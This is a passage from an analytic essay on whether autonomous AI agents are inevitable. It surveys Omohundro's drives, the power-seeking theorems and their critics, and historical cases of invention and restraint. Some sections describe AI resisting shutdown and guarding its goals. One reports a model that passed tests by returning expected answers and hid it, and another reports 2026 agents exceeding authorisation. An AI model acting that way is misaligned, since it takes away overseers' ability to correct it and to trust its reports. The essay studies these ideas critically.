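An agent does as well as a tool when actions don't help, and can do better when they do. Gwern allows that someone could accept this and still think the two are equally intelligent, since the claim is only that the agent is at least as intelligent as the tool.

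The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but developers don't start with the best possible agent. Gwern states two of the conditions, which are that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough future for the benefits of its exploration to outweigh the drawbacks. He also concedes that agents are harder to build and may need much more computing power to train.

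The proof also leaves out the expense and harm of the actions. Suppose a program reads scans for 1,000 patients a month and gets 900 right. An agent version can also order a second scan, and once it has learned which patients need one, it gets 950 right. Comparing 950 with 900 leaves out the learning period. If that lasts six months, with 300 needless scans a month, the hospital pays for 1,800 scans that help nobody and expose patients to radiation.

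The same reasoning can favour supervision. A person and an agent together can do everything the agent can do alone, since the person can approve whatever it proposes. So the best supervised agent can't be worse than the best unsupervised one, provided that approval takes no time and the person learns when not to interfere. In practice, approval does take time and people interfere when they shouldn't, just as agents take actions they shouldn't. Both versions of the proof are valid, but a hospital can't use either to decide whether to let the program order scans.

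### Capable systems that are not agents

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. His reason is that a large language model gets most of its ability by learning to predict the next word in a huge, fixed body of text, which requires no action. He estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, went into this predictor. A small addition then turned it into a useful chatbot. Barak doesn't deny that people will build agents, and he doesn't insist on keeping a human in every loop.

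That proportion is out of date, because developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, the kind of training Gwern expected to matter. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Still, GPT-3.5 is good evidence that a system can become quite capable without choosing its own data or acting on anything.

This is weaker evidence that such systems will stay tools. If a light addition is enough to turn a predictor into an agent, then anyone who has the predictor can make an agent with little extra work. Tallinn made this point to Karnofsky in 2011. Gwern adds that GPT-3, an earlier model, could already imitate agents well, although it was trained only to predict text.

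Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed another alternative in 2019. He thinks advanced AI could consist of many specialised services, with one translating documents, another designing circuits and a third testing the designs. Together they could do almost anything, but no single system would pursue a goal across all of them. Gwern lists Drexler's report as an argument that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

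Bostrom, in a passage that Gwern quotes, objects that an economy contains too many tasks, changing too quickly, for people to write special software for each, so software that learns new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. Drexler's scheme can meet this objection if one of its services is creating new services. But somebody then has to decide which services to create and how to combine them, and as the services get faster, it becomes more tempting to automate those decisions too.

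Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, wants to design AI without agency. The "Scientist AI" that he and his colleagues proposed in 2025 has two parts. One forms theories about the world to explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with an estimate of how uncertain each answer is. The system does not pursue goals. People could use it for research, or to estimate the chance that an agent's next action would do harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

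The argument from learning directly challenges Bengio's Scientist AI, because a scientist who is never allowed to run experiments will probably fall behind one who is. The system could propose experiments for people to carry out, but waiting for them would slow it down. If a Scientist AI matched the best agents on difficult work, it would refute the claim that high capability requires agency. Other people could still build agents, so the result would be weaker evidence about whether AI will become autonomous in practice.

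### Tools that recommend becoming agents

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, argues that a capable AI tool would itself propose becoming an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources she controls. Those resources include the tool, which may be cleverer than anything else she has. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This needn't be explicit in the plan. It could happen as a side effect, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it advises.

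One reader objected that a tool told to make a million paper clips and stop would not create an agent that keeps making them. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains.

The argument requires a tool that evaluates plans involving itself. A route planner only compares roads, so it would not propose connecting itself to the steering wheel. A general adviser on business strategy might well propose something similar, but a person would still have to carry out the plan. Ranking a plan first is different from trying to bring it about, although Armstrong calls the tool "motivated" to become an agent. Karnofsky had already called it a category error to speak of such programs as wanting things. Another reader raised the more plausible danger that people will keep making a tool slightly more of an agent because each small step seems like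 a good idea at the time.

### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro, unlike Armstrong, starts with a system that has goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he describes several "drives" that he expects to find in sufficiently advanced systems of any design. He defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The following year he explained these drives to AI researchers with the example of a chess-playing robot, in a talk later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

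Omohundro imagines a robot that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal of playing chess, and says it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess." The robot has a reason to improve its own software, because a better algorithm helps in every later game. Before changing itself, it needs a clear statement of its goal, since a careless change might produce a future version that no longer plays chess. For the same reason, it will protect the goal from anyone who tries to alter it. It will resist people who try to unplug it, because an unplugged robot plays no games, and it will gather energy, materials and computing time, because these allow more or better chess.

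This describes behaviour and doesn't require the robot to feel anything. Mitchell and colleagues point out that philosophers usually explain an agent's actions by its beliefs and desires, and that AI systems aren't known to have either. A machine that resisted its owners would be just as hard to switch off if it had no mental states.

Omohundro also gives a reason why a system with inconsistent preferences might come to resemble the single-minded robot. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, using up fuel without ending up anywhere she likes better. A competitor could exploit such preferences for money. Economists have proved that an agent is safe from these losses only if it behaves as if it were maximising a single measure of value, called a utility function. Omohundro expects that a system able to rewrite itself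 will find and remove its inconsistencies before anyone exploits them.

Much depends on the exact goal. A robot that values every future game and gives no weight to its owner's wishes has a reason to stop her from unplugging it. It loses that reason if its goal counts a game as worthless whenever the robot has interfered with the plug. But such a goal is hard to write without loopholes, and the machine will be better than its designers at finding them.

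Omohundro comes close to saying that self-improvement is strictly inevitable. He calls it "in some sense a force of nature" and thinks trying to prevent it is hopeless, because a capable system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. But he ends by urging engineers to build human values into their systems, which would be pointless advice if the harmful drives were bound to appear whatever engineers did.

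### The power-seeking theorems

Some researchers replied that arguments of this kind project human ambition onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) shows that a tendency to seek power can arise from the structure of a situation, without human-like instincts.

A formal version of the argument uses a standard model called a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in one of a finite number of states and chooses an action, which leads to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is close to 1, they count almost as much as immediate ones.

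Suppose a robot is at a fork where going left shuts it down for good and going right lets it settle permanently in any one of three rooms. If only its long-run average reward counts, its optimal policy is to reach whichever of these four outcomes has the highest reward. Four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and going right is optimal in the other 18. With 999 rooms, going right would be optimal for 99.9 per cent of the assignments.

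The theorems generalise this count. Roughly, if the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of everything available after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second. A machine that has shut down can reach only one outcome, so staying on is optimal for most rearrangements. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

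They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well a system could do from a state s, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the system can collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the system cannot affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into an amount per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A junction that leads directly to three rooms where the robot can stay has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

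Power in this sense can be harmless. The same mathematics suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase, because it would have fewer options afterward.

The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite worlds that the system can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expect their main conclusions to apply there too. The results about shutdown also assume that the system maximises its average reward over an unlimited future.

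The most important condition for the question of inevitability is that "most" gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight. Engineers don't choose rewards at random. The designer of the robot at the fork can give shutdown the highest reward whenever its owner presses a button, which selects one of the six orders in which the robot goes left. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't favour harmful power-seeking. They add that they don't yet understand when a system that seeks power in their sense will take it away from others.

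*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later removed the requirement of optimality. Its result requires only that changing some setting can redirect a system from one outcome to another. One example is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks outcome A if the number is 1, and outcome B otherwise. It picks B for five of the six settings, although it isn't optimising anything. The theorem doesn't cover a procedure that picks A at every setting. This version is closer to real systems, because training can redirect AI models towards a vast range of outcomes, but it still depends on counting settings, and developers don't choose settings at random.

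*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) counts only goals that are consistent with how a system behaved in training. The more patient the system is, the more of these goals favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation, because shutdown gives a reward only once while other states can give it repeatedly. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, in total, compared with only 2 when γ is 0.5. Designers who can limit how far ahead a system plans can therefore weaken the tendency, but this makes the system less suited to long projects, which people also want AI for.

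### From useful to sought

Even if power would help with most goals, capable systems might not pursue it. Thorstad separates these two claims in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, whereas Bostrom's best-known statement of the idea combines them. Money would help most people get most of what they want, but very few rob banks, because robbery is risky and conflicts with other things they care about.

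In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the idea by supposing that a machine's desires are picked at random, to represent our ignorance of what it will want. He finds that rational agents with random desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and keep more options open for later. He thinks these biases give at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligent machines would by default cause a catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also uses randomness, defining a convergent goal as one that an agent with randomly generated utilities is likely to choose over the alternative.

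*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes more broadly from Gallow's work that showing that AI agents will seek power in a harmful sense requires substantial assumptions about how they work and what motivates them. This seems right, and it counts against any claim that power-seeking follows from intelligence alone. But the assumptions may still be true of the systems that companies are building. Gallow's work shortens Omohundro's list of worrying tendencies, but one of the biases he identifies, towards preserving present desires, remains on it.

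*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the idea that an intelligent agent has one overriding goal. Evolution gave people many motives and no single utility function, and the paper argues that truly intelligent machines would have to be just as flexible. That is a good reason to doubt that a machine would pursue one goal, such as playing chess, at the expense of everything else, but less of a reason to doubt that it would resist being shut down, since a machine with many goals can't pursue any of them when it is off.

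### Whether a machine would choose its own goals

None of these arguments is about goal autonomy in the strict sense. A chess robot that fights off its owner still serves the purpose its makers gave it. Omohundro's reasoning even counts against goal autonomy, because it implies that the robot will protect its original goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) calls this tendency "goal integrity" and lists it among the standard predictions.

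Totschnig argues that a general intelligence may change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. For example, engineers might tell a machine to promote health, which it at first takes to mean the absence of disease. After learning more medicine and psychology, it finds that this definition leaves out loneliness and treats harmless conditions that nobody minds having as unhealthy. It then has to decide what its goal means, because its instructions don't settle that. After enough of these revisions, its makers might not recognise the goal. Gwern notes a related problem, which is that a system confined to answering questions may change its definition of "staying inside the box" as it learns more.

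*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the assumption that a rational agent must protect its goals. The relevant kind of rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal of its own. Even Omohundro allows exceptions to his rule. In a conflict, for example, a machine might gain by giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting its opponents see it, which would deter attacks.

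These arguments make goal autonomy harder to rule out, but they don't show that a capable machine would change its goals, let alone that every capable machine must. They also weaken Omohundro's prediction, because a machine whose goals can drift can't be relied on to defend them. Anyone who thinks that advanced AI will inevitably guard its goals and also inevitably choose its own has to explain how both can be true.

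### What the incidents of 2026 show about aims

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. An online supplement to it, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, argues that training systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven and more like agents. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem. Some users reported that it hid this. Nobody had asked it to cheat, but training rewards whatever passes the tests, including undetected cheating.

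In 2026 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed more serious cases in which AI agents had acted beyond what people had authorised. Some of these cases affected other organisations, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work afterwards.

An agent may overstep its limits because it is pursuing its assigned task, or the score attached to that task, by means that nobody permitted. It may also have acquired an aim of its own. Investigators can try to distinguish these explanations by changing the task. If the agent oversteps only when doing so helps with the task, the assigned task explains its behaviour. If it seeks the same thing, such as wider access or continued operation, across unrelated tasks that don't benefit from it, an independent aim becomes more likely. Even then, the aim might be a habit that earned rewards in training.

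The cases that developers disclosed arose largely while agents were working on tests or training tasks that people had set, so the simpler explanation is that the agents pursued those tasks in unintended ways, rather than having independent aims. The cases still support part of Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot's resistance also comes entirely from the goal its makers gave it. They are poor evidence of how common the behaviour is, since the disclosures describe runs that went wrong and give little information about how many stayed within their limits.

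The reason an agent enters a system without permission matters a good deal to whether autonomy is inevitable, though it makes little difference to the system's owner. If the agent oversteps because overstepping raises its score, its developers can change the scoring, narrow its access or require a person to approve the riskiest steps. A more capable agent may find gaps in each of these measures, so the developers would have to keep improving them for as long as they kept improving the agent.

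## The history of invention, failed bans and technologies held back

Barnett and colleagues think history shows that limits on a technology as useful as AI agents don't last. They say people have never permanently gone without a technology that offered large and quick rewards. If they are right, history supports two premises of the inevitability argument: that someone will build autonomous systems and that nothing will prevent this for long.

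### Mechanize's argument from the past

The argument starts from the fact that inventions build on earlier ones. People could not make telescopes before they had learned to grind lenses, or electric lights before they could generate electricity. Players of strategy games call a chart of such dependencies a "tech tree". Barnett and colleagues hold that humanity discovers this tree and cannot choose its shape.

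If so, different people should often make the same invention at about the same time, and they do. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in a molten mineral called cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the American patent office for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

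They also point to similarities between societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the ancestors of the Aztecs and the Spaniards had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet according to Barnett and colleagues, both peoples had irrigated fields, street grids around central squares, currency, the concept of zero, tax officials and professional armies. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

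In the last step, on bans, Barnett and colleagues grant that governments restrict nuclear power, but they think this was easy because coal, oil, gas and dams do the same job for about the same price. They consider the real test to be a technology that nothing else can replace, and they list failed attempts to restrict such technologies. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them. Catholic rulers licensed and censored the printing press in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Since AI could in principle do any task, Barnett and colleagues expect it to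 be very hard to hold back.

### How often people make the same discovery

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, gave 148 examples in the best-known list of multiple discoveries, cases in which several people independently find the same thing at about the same time. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), the two sociologists searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five men with a claim to the steamboat and at least six with a claim to the electric railway. They asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. They answered that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, though nobody can know this in advance.

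The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. He proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person ever made, and Barnett and colleagues quote him in support. Part of his case was that scientists rediscover things even when nobody has heard of the original discovery. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that the work of the chemist Henry Cavendish contained many findings that remained unknown after his death, and that other scientists made them again. Merton also noticed that scientists are anxious to publish first, which would make little sense if they didn't expect someone else to make the same discovery. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises the resulting view of single discoveries as "merely forestalled multiples", which implies that someone else would have made Darwin's discovery if he hadn't.

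This makes the theory hard to test, because it fits discoveries made by one person as well as those made independently by two. When there is only one discoverer, a second may have stopped working on the problem after reading the first one's paper.

Two years later, Merton added a caution that Barnett and colleagues leave out. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that inevitability holds "only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the problem and failed. Nobody could therefore say how many competent people a problem needs before a solution becomes likely within a given time. If funders cut the number of people working on a problem, he warned, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval." He was arguing against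 officials who wanted to save money by ending "wasteful duplication" in research. But his reasoning also implies that a government that wanted to slow a technology should start by reducing the number of people working on it.

A simple model shows how a long list of multiples can exist alongside many missed discoveries. Suppose there are 1,000 possible discoveries and 1,000 researchers, each of whom hits on one of them at random. The share of discoveries that exactly k people make is then close to

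λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the average number of researchers per discovery, here 1. This is called a Poisson distribution. About 368 discoveries go to one person each, 184 to two people and 80 to three or more, so a historian could collect more than 260 multiples. But another 368 possible discoveries go to nobody, and no archive contains them. Of course, people keep searching. A second thousand researchers would leave only about 135 discoveries unmade, and after five such rounds about seven would remain. Random search finds nearly everything in the end, provided that people go on looking and nobody stops them.

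Real researchers don't search at random. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiple discoveries in more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as multiples when later scientists began to cite them in place of the same older work, and compared these with earlier collections, including 264 cases of Merton's from 1600 to 1950. The Poisson model fitted poorly. The distribution had a long tail, in which a few discoveries had a great many discoverers. They conclude that multiple discoveries are not independent of one another, and think their results support Merton's main claim that breakthroughs come from the historical situation more than from individual genius. Their measure is rather generous, though, because two papers can replace the same old method with two different new ones, as when doctors abandon one treatment for either of two better drugs.

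None of these collections shows what share of all discoveries are multiples, because their compilers were looking for multiples. *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy's review of research on innovation, gathers studies that come closer to a full count.

| Field and period | Sign of independent discovery | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and natural science, 1966 | Scientists reported that someone had beaten them to their current project | About 2.5% of projects |
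| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | Separate teams worked out the shapes of closely related proteins | 2.9% of proteins |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduced the same new technical term in one year | 5.6% of terms, probably an overestimate |
| American patents, 1998–2014 | Two parties disputed who had invented something first | 0.02% of applications |

Clancy uses figures like these to estimate what might happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2 per cent chance of publishing it in any year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is 0.98 to the power of 20, or 67 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it is 54 per cent. So if one person fails to publish a typical idea, it will more likely than not stay unpublished for two decades.

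That is hard to reconcile with the claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. It weakens what Barnett and colleagues say about AI much less, because the calculation treats all ideas alike. Clancy finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people already know will be big. Aluminium smelting and the telephone were big ideas, and so are AI agents. Several wealthy companies are racing to improve these agents, so the work would continue if one of them closed.

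But multiple discovery shows only that an invention doesn't depend on one inventor. Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler independently built their first motor cars in the mid-1880s, about 100 kilometres apart, so the car would have been invented even if one of them had not built his. Today almost every country requires drivers to pass a test, and many make owners buy insurance. Whether those laws work doesn't depend on how many people invented the car. Similarly, several laboratories may develop agents that can run a company without asking anyone, but that doesn't settle whether the law will let those agents sign contracts.

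### What separated societies did differently

Kelly made much the same case as Mechanize some years earlier. The essay *Progression of the Inevitable* explains that proving it would require rerunning history and getting the same inventions in roughly the same order. Since that is impossible, the nearest substitute is to compare societies that developed apart.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of a company that builds AI to assist workers, thinks the comparison between Spain and Mexico counts against Mechanize's argument. He points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one more than 60 miles long, but moved goods along them without wagons. Historians often explain this by the lack of horses and oxen. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded them with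 packs rather than hitching them to carts.

He may be too quick to dismiss the lack of draft animals as an explanation, since a cart is worth far less without something strong to pull it. But Barnett and colleagues can't rely too heavily on this explanation either. If a society needed oxen before it would use the wheel, then local accidents, which differ between societies, helped decide which known inventions it adopted. The Incas and the Spaniards also both needed records but used very different tools to keep them. The Incas governed millions of people without writing, keeping their records on knotted cords.

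Drago adds cases in which people lost an invention or went without it for a very long time. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen made a geared machine that calculated the movements of the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. The knowledge of how to make Roman concrete was lost for even longer. A defender of Mechanize can say that the world eventually got complex gears and good concrete. Drago answers that a theory that allows any amount of time can't be proved wrong.

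An invention's effect also depended on when and where it appeared. Printers in China used movable type some 400 years before Gutenberg, but it had a much smaller effect there than in Europe, which it transformed within a lifetime. A Chinese printer needed thousands of different characters, while a European printer needed a few dozen letters.

Wars offer a more recent test, because they cut scientists off from one another. Clancy reports that scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent after the First World War broke out. Researchers compared the titles of the two sides' papers to see whether they were still making the same discoveries, and found that the titles grew less alike every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely entered. When the barriers between the two countries came down, the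 Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got help from a Soviet colleague on a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years.

This shows that rich, well-educated societies facing similar problems can work on different things for decades. They may still pursue the same thing when they consider it vital, as the same two blocs did when they built hydrogen bombs within a few years of each other.

### The argument from trend

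Ray Kurzweil bases a different argument for inevitability on his "law of accelerating returns". He argues that each generation of information technology helps people build the next, so progress speeds up. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* describes his main evidence, that computing performance has doubled about every two years for well over a century. At that rate, performance doubles fifty times in a hundred years, which multiplies it by about a million billion. Kurzweil extends this trend to predict that by 2029 machines will pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a person, and that the singularity will come by 2045.

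Chip makers worked to keep computing power growing steadily, although Kurzweil thinks its steady growth through wars and depressions suggests that nobody controls it. From the 1990s until 2016, they published shared plans setting out what each part of the industry had to achieve, and by when, to maintain the usual rate of progress. Kurzweil has also been criticized in Communications of the ACM for assuming that a new technology will always be ready when an old one reaches its limits. Even a perfect forecast of computing power would only help predict whether autonomous systems are possible and how much they will cost. It would not show what limits people will set on them, just as the growth of engine power since 1900 would not have shown what the speed limit would be.

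### What the failed bans were trying to do

The bans that Barnett and colleagues cite did fail, but most of the governments involved weren't trying to do without the technology.

Britain banned exports of textile machinery from the 1770s, while its own mills used the machines, and gave up the ban in 1843. The American government similarly wanted strong encryption for itself and hoped to keep it from foreigners and criminals. Its main domestic proposal, the Clipper chip of 1993, would have given officials a key to conversations encrypted with the chip. Both governments were trying to keep an advantage for themselves, which gave everyone else a reason to break the rules. A smuggler can get rich by taking a design out of the only country that has it, but has fewer customers if all the countries that could build the machine have agreed not to use it and punish those who do.

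Even export bans have sometimes held for a long time. Chinese rulers kept silk-making out of Europe until about the sixth century, although silk had sold there at very high prices for hundreds of years. Encryption is a much better guide to AI than silk in one respect, because software can cross a border in seconds, though the chips and power stations used to train the largest models can't be moved that quickly.

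Catholic rulers wanted to control what people printed, not to abolish the printing press. Barnett and colleagues judge them by whether Protestantism grew. It grew across northern Europe but made little headway in Spain and Italy, where the Inquisition policed books closely. Censorship was only one reason for this, but a control that fails across a continent can still have a large effect in the places that enforce it.

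Nuclear weapons are the strongest example, because they give their owners an enormous military advantage and have no substitute. Nobody prevented their invention, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb only four years after the United States. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today, even though many others have the money and the skill to build them. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart around 1990. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

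So the bomb supports the claim that someone will build a technology of this kind, but counts against the claim that everyone will then have to adopt it. Virtually all jobs would be automated only if the second claim were true.

### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, takes the opposite approach from Mechanize. Her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists technologies that people have pursued slowly or not at all, even though someone stood to gain from them. Her examples include human cloning, the genetic modification of people, biological weapons, nuclear power, geoengineering and some vaccines. Here are five of the clearest cases, with what happened despite the restraint.

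| Technology | What people held back | For how long | What happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | The birth of a cloned child | Since 1996, when scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep | Laboratories cloned human embryos for research, and monkeys |
| Germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children inherit | The birth of edited children | Until 2018, three years after an international summit called it irresponsible to proceed | The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos that became three children, and went to prison for three years |
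| Biological weapons | Open development and stockpiling | Since a treaty took effect in 1975 | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme into the early 1990s |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Approval of new reactors | 1978 to 2012 | Existing reactors kept running and still supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity |
| Vaccines against group A streptococcus | Human trials in the United States | From the 1970s to the 2000s | The bacteria went on killing about half a million people a year worldwide |

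The reasons for restraint in these cases were very different. American electricity companies stopped ordering reactors largely because costs had risen sharply and demand had slowed, even before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned the public against nuclear power. Germany made a political choice to close its last working reactors in 2023, during an energy crisis. Biological weapons are hard to aim and can infect the army that uses them, so many generals didn't much want them. Grace herself suggests that such weapons may not be very useful.

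The Soviet biological weapons programme is a warning for anyone who hopes to restrain AI by treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, broke it on a vast scale almost at once. The later Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. But it is also easier to check whether a factory is making nerve gas than whether a company's AI agents wait for approval.

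Germline editing shows another kind of restraint. He Jiankui had the skill, equipment and willing parents he needed to use the technology, and he used it. The Chinese government jailed him, and scientists around the world condemned him. If technologies were strictly inevitable once they became possible, others should soon have followed him. Grace finds it notable that so many countries hold back from modifying people's genes even though they have no formal agreement to do so. The restraint may be weakening, since in 2025 American start-ups announced plans to develop embryo editing for parents.

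Lists like Grace's and Mechanize's are both biased because their examples were chosen to make a point. The bias is harder to correct in lists like Grace's, because a technology that nobody pursued may not even have a name, let alone the patents, companies and museum exhibits that a successful invention leaves behind. The restraints that historians can find are mostly those that provoked a public argument. A fairer test would list technologies when they first became feasible, record how large and quick their rewards seemed at the time, and follow them all for decades. Without such a study, nobody can say what proportion of tempting technologies people have turned down.

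### Whether cloning was easy to give up

Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that it has offered nobody a quick advantage. They say that even a mature cloning industry would need many decades, if not centuries, to give a country a meaningful lead.

Much of this argument is right. But thirty years without human cloning is weak evidence about whether companies can resist AI agents, because cloning would have taken much longer to produce results, and those results would have been uncertain. If a government had begun cloning its best physicists in 1997, the oldest clones would now be in their late twenties. They would share the physicists' genes but not their teachers or their luck, and some would have chosen other careers. A company that buys AI agents can hope to see results within the year.

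However, the reply covers only competition between nations. Cloning offered no quick national advantage, but it did offer a quick private profit, because infertile couples and parents who had lost a child would have paid for it at once. In vitro fertilisation, which combines egg and sperm in a laboratory, had the same kind of market. After the first birth in 1978, clinics spread around the world, and more than ten million children have now been born this way. Nothing similar happened with cloning. People gave up the profit, partly because cloning remained dangerous for mother and child, and partly because many countries banned it.

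Drago's more general complaint is that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim as they go. They begin by saying that technologies appear almost by themselves once the prerequisites exist, but by the time they discuss cloning, they claim this only for technologies with overwhelming and immediate benefits. Drago suspects that they decide whether a technology's benefits were overwhelming after seeing whether people built it. This is a fair criticism of how they handle some of the examples, but the narrower claim could still be tested if its supporters said in advance which advantages count.

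The condition about substitutes is also awkward for Mechanize. Barnett and colleagues say that people can easily restrain a technology when a substitute does the job about as well for nearly the same price. For many tasks, a supervised agent is such a substitute for an unsupervised one. An owner who keeps the final say over a company's aims loses very little speed, as the arithmetic of delay showed. By Mechanize's own rule, then, this form of authority should be among the easier things to protect. Having a clerk check every insurance claim should be harder to protect under the same rule.

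People can also create a substitute where none exists. Drago's example is renewable energy. For a long time nothing could compete with coal and oil, so governments subsidised solar and wind power while they were still too expensive to sell, and manufacturers made them cheaper as they produced more. He wants investors to do the same for AI that assists people, starting now, while ordinary workers still have wages to spend on it. He calls this "differential technological development", which means deliberately speeding up the safer technology so that it is ready before or alongside the dangerous one. He also cites the moon landing, which the American government paid for to beat the Soviet Union, long before any market would have.

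Drago has a business interest in this strategy, as Mechanize has in its own. His energy example is also limited, because coal and solar power supply the same electricity, while assistive and autonomous AI meet different needs. Some buyers of AI want to stop paying people, and a tool that assists employees can't let them do so, however cheap it becomes.

### What a delay is worth

The history of thalidomide suggests that delaying a technology can be worthwhile even if it arrives in the end, whereas Mechanize treats such a delay as a kind of defeat. A German company began selling the drug in 1957 as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the drug regulator, kept refusing to approve it because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. By the end of 1961, doctors had worked out that it was causing severe birth defects.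 More than 10,000 children around the world were affected, but very few of them were American. In 1998, when doctors knew whom the drug would harm, the same regulator approved it to treat a complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against pregnancy.

Delay is useful in this way only if people learn something in the meantime, and it can also kill. If a vaccine against group A streptococcus would have worked, people died in every year without trials whom it could have saved. Barnett and colleagues apply this point to AI, arguing that automation would bring medical cures to billions of people sooner. Whether it is worse to act too late or too early depends on whether the mistake can be put right. A country that approves a good vaccine ten years late can start using it the next day, but it may have no way to take back its institutions if it hands them to machines ten years too early.

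Small changes in law and money can also shift the date of an invention. Whittle applied for a patent on his jet engine in 1930, but the British Air Ministry took little interest, so he didn't run one until 1937. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, suggests that patents may speed up invention because each inventor fears that a competitor will patent the result first. He finds support for this in the history of major inventions, though not in all of it. If the reward speeds inventors up, a government can slow them down by changing it. In AI it might do so through liability rules, or by declining to buy systems that act without approval.

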